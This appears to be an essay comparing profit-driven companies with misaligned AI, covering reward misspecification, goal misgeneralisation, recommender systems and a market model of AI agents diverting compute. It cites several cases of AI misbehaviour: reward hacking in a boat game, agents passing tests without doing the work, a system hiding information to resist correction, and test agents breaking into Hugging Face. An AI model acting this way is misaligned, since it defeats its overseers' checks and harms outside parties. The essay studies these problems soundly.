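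Investors do not seem to have severely punished OpenAI for its caution in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A day after that news, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may have thought the delay unimportant or preferred it to another accident.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the best evidence of caution for its own sake, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the model had reached the public. But the decision may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests, since a model that exceeds its instructions could damage paying customers' computers. Clearer evidence would be a company giving up a profitable product because of a danger to outsiders that no customer, court or regulator was likely to discover. Such cases are hard to find, partly because a company that kept quiet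 about the danger would get no credit for its restraint.

Amodei's call and OpenAI's request in September for mandatory national rules are similarly ambiguous. A company that fears a disaster would want its rivals to slow down too, but so would one that has already had to slow down and doesn't want to lose customers. Small competitors might also find strict rules harder to afford. The rules could benefit the public whatever a company's motive, but the motive affects which rules the company will support and whether it will follow them when they become inconvenient.

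These companies have no non-commercial counterpart of similar size, so nobody can say how much safer development would be without the profit motive. Governments also have their own reasons to race. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The safety accord he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary.

If the legal threat to AI developers weakens, as it did for DuPont around 1980, their behaviour will be better evidence of their motives than their statements. If they remain as cautious after the current investigations end and the next rival moves ahead, their caution will be much harder to attribute to fear of the consequences.

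## Misaligned companies and misaligned AI systems

People who delegate a task can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy and often get the proxy instead. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, where the *principal* delegates the task and the *agent* carries it out. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and managers have it with their staff.

AI developers have the same problem with software. They often train a system with a *reward function*, a formula that scores its behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to earn plenty of points by circling the same targets, and it never finished the race.

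Harris and other critics see a company that pursues clicks and an AI system that pursues the wrong goal as two versions of the same problem. The two are similar in structure, but solving one may not help solve the other.

### Contracts and rewards with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete because it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

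Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which also apply to rewards. Nobody can think of every circumstance, and covering all the foreseeable ones may cost too much. Some things that matter cannot be proved in court, just as there are some that developers do not know how to turn into a reward. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful designers.

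Suppose a developer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom fill that gap in her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed.

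Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that an AI system will need some way to consult the norms of the society around it. A rule against disturbing anything would not be enough, because people would accept the loss of the vase if the boxes held medical equipment for badly injured patients.

A weakness of the comparison is that the worker had interests of her own before she signed the contract, while the robot's only objective is the one its designers gave it. In principle, that objective could be identical to theirs. But if the reward differs from what they want, a conflict of interest arises, and a very capable system might even hide information to stop them from correcting the reward.

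Economists have also found that a weaker reward can work better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. If only part of a job is measurable, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a fixed salary may be better. By the same reasoning, the developer of a self-driving car might weaken the reward for speed so that the car still makes room for other drivers.

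### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that optimizing an incomplete objective can cause unlimited harm. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only *J* of them. Because resources are limited, the system eventually has to reduce the attributes its objective omits to keep increasing the ones it includes.

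Suppose a system can increase watching time only by reducing sleep. Its first step adds 8 units of enjoyment, its second adds 4, its third adds 2, and so on. Each step also reduces wellbeing by 3 units through lost sleep, and the objective does not include this loss.

| Steps taken | Total enjoyment gained | Total wellbeing lost | Net effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
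| 3 | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 30 | −14 |

The system helps users at first. But it continues because watching time keeps rising, and users end up worse off than when it started.

The theorem is that this happens with every fixed, incomplete objective if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Formally, for every *u*, the set of states *s* that are possible (*C*(*s*) ≤ 0) and whose value to people, *U*(*s*), is at least *u* must be closed and bounded. Diminishing returns, as in the example, help satisfy this condition. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If users could never lose more than 9 units through lost sleep, the system would have to stop after three steps, and users would still be better off.

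A company that maximises profit also has an incomplete objective, since profit leaves out the neighbours' clean air. But it usually stops well before the damage becomes unlimited, as Pigou's factory owner does when making another unit would lose him money. The theorem concerns a system that never stops optimising, so it is a better guide to very capable future systems than to a company or a present-day chatbot.

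Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is to make the system leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain by its own measure is a real gain. This is hard because nobody can list all the attributes. Another is to keep revising the objective, for instance by telling the system to protect sleep after its second step. They proved that revision can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct them.

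Governments revise companies' objectives in much the same way when they tax pollution. They can be slow to do this, as they were with leaded petrol, so the same remedy might fail with an AI system that acts much faster than a company.

### A sound reward and the wrong goal

An AI system may learn the wrong goal even when its reward describes the task perfectly. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system learns a goal that earns full reward in training but differs from the intended one in new situations.

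In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how this can happen with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the software only for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the software often ran past the coin to the end. Going right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

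The software still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but on the way to the wrong place. A very capable system with the wrong goal would be more dangerous than an incompetent one because it would pursue that goal effectively.

Moving the coin in some of the training levels greatly reduces the problem, but developers can do this only if they notice the ambiguity. They could easily miss a similar ambiguity when training a system on millions of documents and tasks. Commercial pressure might make them look less carefully, but it did not cause the mistake in CoinRun, where nobody profited from the character's behavior.

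### Whose goals the system serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate two questions that critics of AI often combine. *Direct alignment* is about whether a system pursues its operator's goals, while *social alignment* is about its effects on everyone, including people outside the transaction. Good incentives bring a company's goals close to society's, but the company still needs a system that does what it intends.

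| | The system does what the company intends | The system does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The company gains by serving people well** | A bank that must refund victims of fraud uses software that blocks fraudulent payments | Google's photo software labels Black people as gorillas |
| **The company gains at people's expense** | A travel company's chatbot recommends a sponsored flight that costs twice as much as another | A seller's AI model, told to stay truthful, invents a material for a watch case |

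In 2015 it became public that Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. The case shows that good incentives are not enough. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the labels probably hurt the company with users, advertisers and its own staff, so it had a strong reason to prevent them. It also had plenty of money and skilled engineers. Yet in 2018 *Wired* found that Google had dealt with the problem by stopping the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, so it could no longer label real gorillas either.

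The sponsored flight is the opposite case, because the chatbot did what its operator asked. Better direct alignment would only make it recommend expensive flights more reliably. The remedy is to change what the company gains from the recommendation or what the law allows.

Making a system more obedient can even increase the harm, as when a chatbot sticks to a swindler's script instead of sometimes warning the victim. Korinek and Balwit therefore recommend more robust engineering for direct alignment and governance for social alignment, because social alignment involves conflicts between individuals and groups. Governance here means enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and designing new norms for AI systems themselves.

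### Corporations as slow AI

In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris describes the software behind social media feeds as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". The software is narrow, since it does little except predict what will keep people scrolling. But "rogue" is misleading, because companies told the software to increase engagement and it did. The problem was therefore mostly one of social alignment.

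Facebook's 2018 change to its feed is a partial exception, because the company had said it wanted friendlier conversations. But managers kept much of the new ranking after their own staff reported its faults, so from then on the result was the company's choice. Harris also says this simple AI was enough to "wreck and break democracy", which goes far beyond what experiments on feeds have found.

Two science fiction writers took the comparison further in December 2017. Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AI" in a talk at a hackers' conference in Leipzig. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology executives feared such a machine because it behaves like their own companies, which pursue growth regardless of the damage.

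But companies consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did. Staff, customers and investors also hold values that are not part of a company's objective, and these values influence what it does. Chiang anticipated this reply and accepted that the people who run corporations can reflect on what they are doing, but argued that capitalism does not reward them for it. The tobacco companies employed thousands of people and still deceived the public for decades, so staff can restrain a company but do not do so reliably.

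Companies must also obey the law, and courts can fine them and send their managers to prison. An AI system has no money to lose, so a court would have to punish its developer or operator instead. This works only if they can control the system.

The comparison is weakest on ability. A company needs months to carry out a plan, and its departments often work against one another, while an AI system may not have these limits. This difference could matter a great deal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes instead of actions, such as a reward for curing cancer by any method. It shows that, under certain conditions, almost every fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough.

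The main condition is that nearly all possible states of the world are much worse for people than the current one. Under this condition, a robot that acts at random is harmless because it falls over and stays there, but a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would probably cause a disaster by rearranging the world to suit that objective. To prevent this, its designers would have to describe their preferences in enormous detail. A clever summary would not be enough, because *k* bits of instructions can carry at most *k* bits of information about what the designers want.

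Marklund and his co-authors also prove that limiting the system's ability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. If their conditions describe the real world, people may have been able to live with profit-seeking companies partly because companies are not very good at achieving their goals. The history of corporations would then be a poor guide to an AI system that is very good at achieving its goals. But the result assumes that the objective never changes, whereas developers can try to build systems that let people correct them.

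### Practising on recommender systems

Vendrov and Nixon argued in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that if feeds are misaligned AI, fixing them might teach researchers how to align more powerful systems. They wanted *recommender systems*, such as YouTube's homepage, to show users what they would choose if they had more information and more time to think.

Vendrov and Nixon's best argument is that recommender systems offer a large and realistic test. Billions of people use these systems, so researchers would soon learn whether a method works. Spies and advertisers constantly try to manipulate them, which tests their robustness harder than a laboratory could. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving misalignment in recommender systems might solve 1% to 10% of the problem for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.

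They also estimated the direct benefit of better recommendations. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of life each year. Making that time 1% better would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence in the numbers.

Vendrov and Nixon gave a different explanation from Harris's for why companies had not already fixed their feeds. They thought the research was difficult and its benefits would go to everyone, so no single company would pay for enough of it. They did not think profit stood in the way, and they expected companies to adopt well-aligned feeds once someone had shown that they were practical and profitable. They put the chance that their account was badly wrong at about 30%. The experiments on feeds give some support to both views, since users disliked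 many of the political posts that ranking promoted but often spent less time on services without ranking.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, made the sharpest criticism. He pointed out in the comments that the post cited only four sources for the harm, two of them news articles, and that a study of phones and concentration could equally be evidence against email. He was unsure whether recommender systems caused a major problem. In October 2021, a note was added to the post acknowledging that the evidence was weak and crediting him with the point.

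Shah also argued that anyone who mainly wants to make AGI safe should work on AGI directly. He doubted that recommender systems closely resemble AGI, because most software trained by rewards seems to repeat what worked before instead of planning something new. Vendrov and Nixon had themselves warned that success with recommender systems might create false confidence. A method that works on a video recommender could fail on a system that understands how people are testing it.

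### Whether market prices could restrain a misaligned system

A company loses money if its AI system neglects its work, so markets might discourage some misalignment without a regulator. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines this possibility. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but the paper gives only his own views.

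In his model, each firm owns some computing capacity. An AI agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without writing the software its owner wants. The owner knows that the agent does this but cannot directly prevent it. The agent maximises

*m* × profit from useful work + proxy score from the unauthorised task

Here *m* is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster that hits all firms at once, such as a cyberattack that spreads between them. The agent diverts capacity until diverting one more unit would lower expected profit by as much as it would raise the proxy score.

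Prices limit how much capacity the agent diverts. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful capacity more profitable. Because the agent's objective includes profit, this gives it more reason to return capacity to useful work. With the figures from one of Pinter's examples, halving useful capacity would make an extra unit of it 59% more valuable if wages stayed the same, and 74% more valuable once they had fallen.

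The shared risk of disaster weakens this restraint. In the model, the probability of a disaster is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*)

where *X* is the total capacity that agents divert and *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. If firms keep a fraction *ρ* of their income after a disaster, then *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*. More diversion raises *q* and lowers *m*, so profit counts for less in the agent's objective. The proxy score does not fall, because passing a test today earns the same credit whether or not disaster strikes tomorrow. The agent therefore diverts even more.

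This can give the same economy more than one possible outcome. In an extreme example, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The probability of disaster is about 14% in the best case and 99% in the worst. Useful work is worth doing if agents expect little diversion, but hardly worth doing if they expect a lot.

In Pinter's basic model, firms can buy too much computing capacity because each ignores its own effect on wages and the risk of disaster. When all of them expand, wages rise and agents divert more capacity, which increases the risk for everyone. Investment is excessive if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk isn't too strong. This means that each extra unit of diversion, by making disaster more likely, causes less than one further unit. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be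 best.

The result can reverse in an economy with two industries. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and customers need both. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the agents that write software divert less. In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. A small tax on capacity in the first industry makes people better off, but the same tax on the second makes them worse off. This exception would disappear if customers could easily replace one product with the other.

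In the model, people may end up worse off if all firms spend more on safety checks of their agents but keep the same capacity, partly because useful production expands and wages rise, which weakens the benefit of the extra checks. But moving a little money from new capacity to checking does make people better off in the basic model.

If owners could stop diversion altogether, they would also invest the right amount. Solving direct alignment would therefore remove the incentive problem, but only because diversion is the model's one source of harm to outsiders. The model leaves out other cases, such as sponsored flights. A tax on capacity would leave the agent's objective unchanged and only give it less capacity to divert.

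The argument about price restraint assumes that the agent gives some weight to profit. An agent that gave weight only to its proxy score would divert all its capacity whatever happened to wages. Nobody knows how much weight, if any, a future system would give to its owner's profits.

Pinter tried to find realistic numbers by asking four language models about 10,000 imaginary software firms, three times each. The language models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if no shared disaster were possible, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it. With their central estimates, the economic model has a single outcome, in which agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%.

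These reassuring figures are weak evidence. The language models had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so their starting figure of 1% to 6.5% without shared risk was a guess. The economic model added at most 0.13 percentage points to it, so the low result is largely an assumption. The twelve answers are also far from independent, because they came from four language models trained on much of the same text. The answers vary greatly outside the central estimates, and two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied imply disaster risks of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests measuring what real agents do.

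### Which AI risks better incentives would reduce

Better incentives would probably do most to reduce haste. If a law made every developer pay for the harm its systems do, or pass the same tests before release, a company would lose less by taking an extra month. This would weaken the pressure to cut corners that the race model describes.

Companies should also neglect testing less often. A test that caught ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 would have been cheap compared with training the model. Companies skip some tests because nobody thought of them, but they will look harder for missing tests if mistakes are expensive.

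Pigou's tax was meant for harm to outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, they harmed a company that had no part in it. Developers that expect to pay for such damage have a reason to isolate their tests properly. Because no company could pay for the largest disasters, governments would also need rules that prevent the most dangerous experiments.

Unsolved technical problems would remain. A developer with no rivals and no shareholders could still train a system that runs past the coin. It would have more time to find the mistake, and public money could pay for more safety research. But even with more funding, researchers may not find a reliable method in time.

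Better incentives for developers would only partly reduce misuse. A company that is liable for fraud committed with its chatbot will try to identify and block scammers. If it releases the model for public download, it can no longer block them. A tax on the developer also does not change the scammers' own incentives.

Rivalry between states would remain too. The Soviet Union built its anthrax factory without shareholders, and a government that wants military AI can exempt itself from the taxes and liability it imposes on companies. Harris recognises this rivalry, saying in his interview with The Diary Of A CEO that countries as well as companies believe they are in a race, and that the people building AGI fear someone with worse values will get there first. That fear does not depend on profit. To slow such a race, governments would need agreements that each could verify, because if only one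 restrained its developers, the others might see a chance to overtake it.
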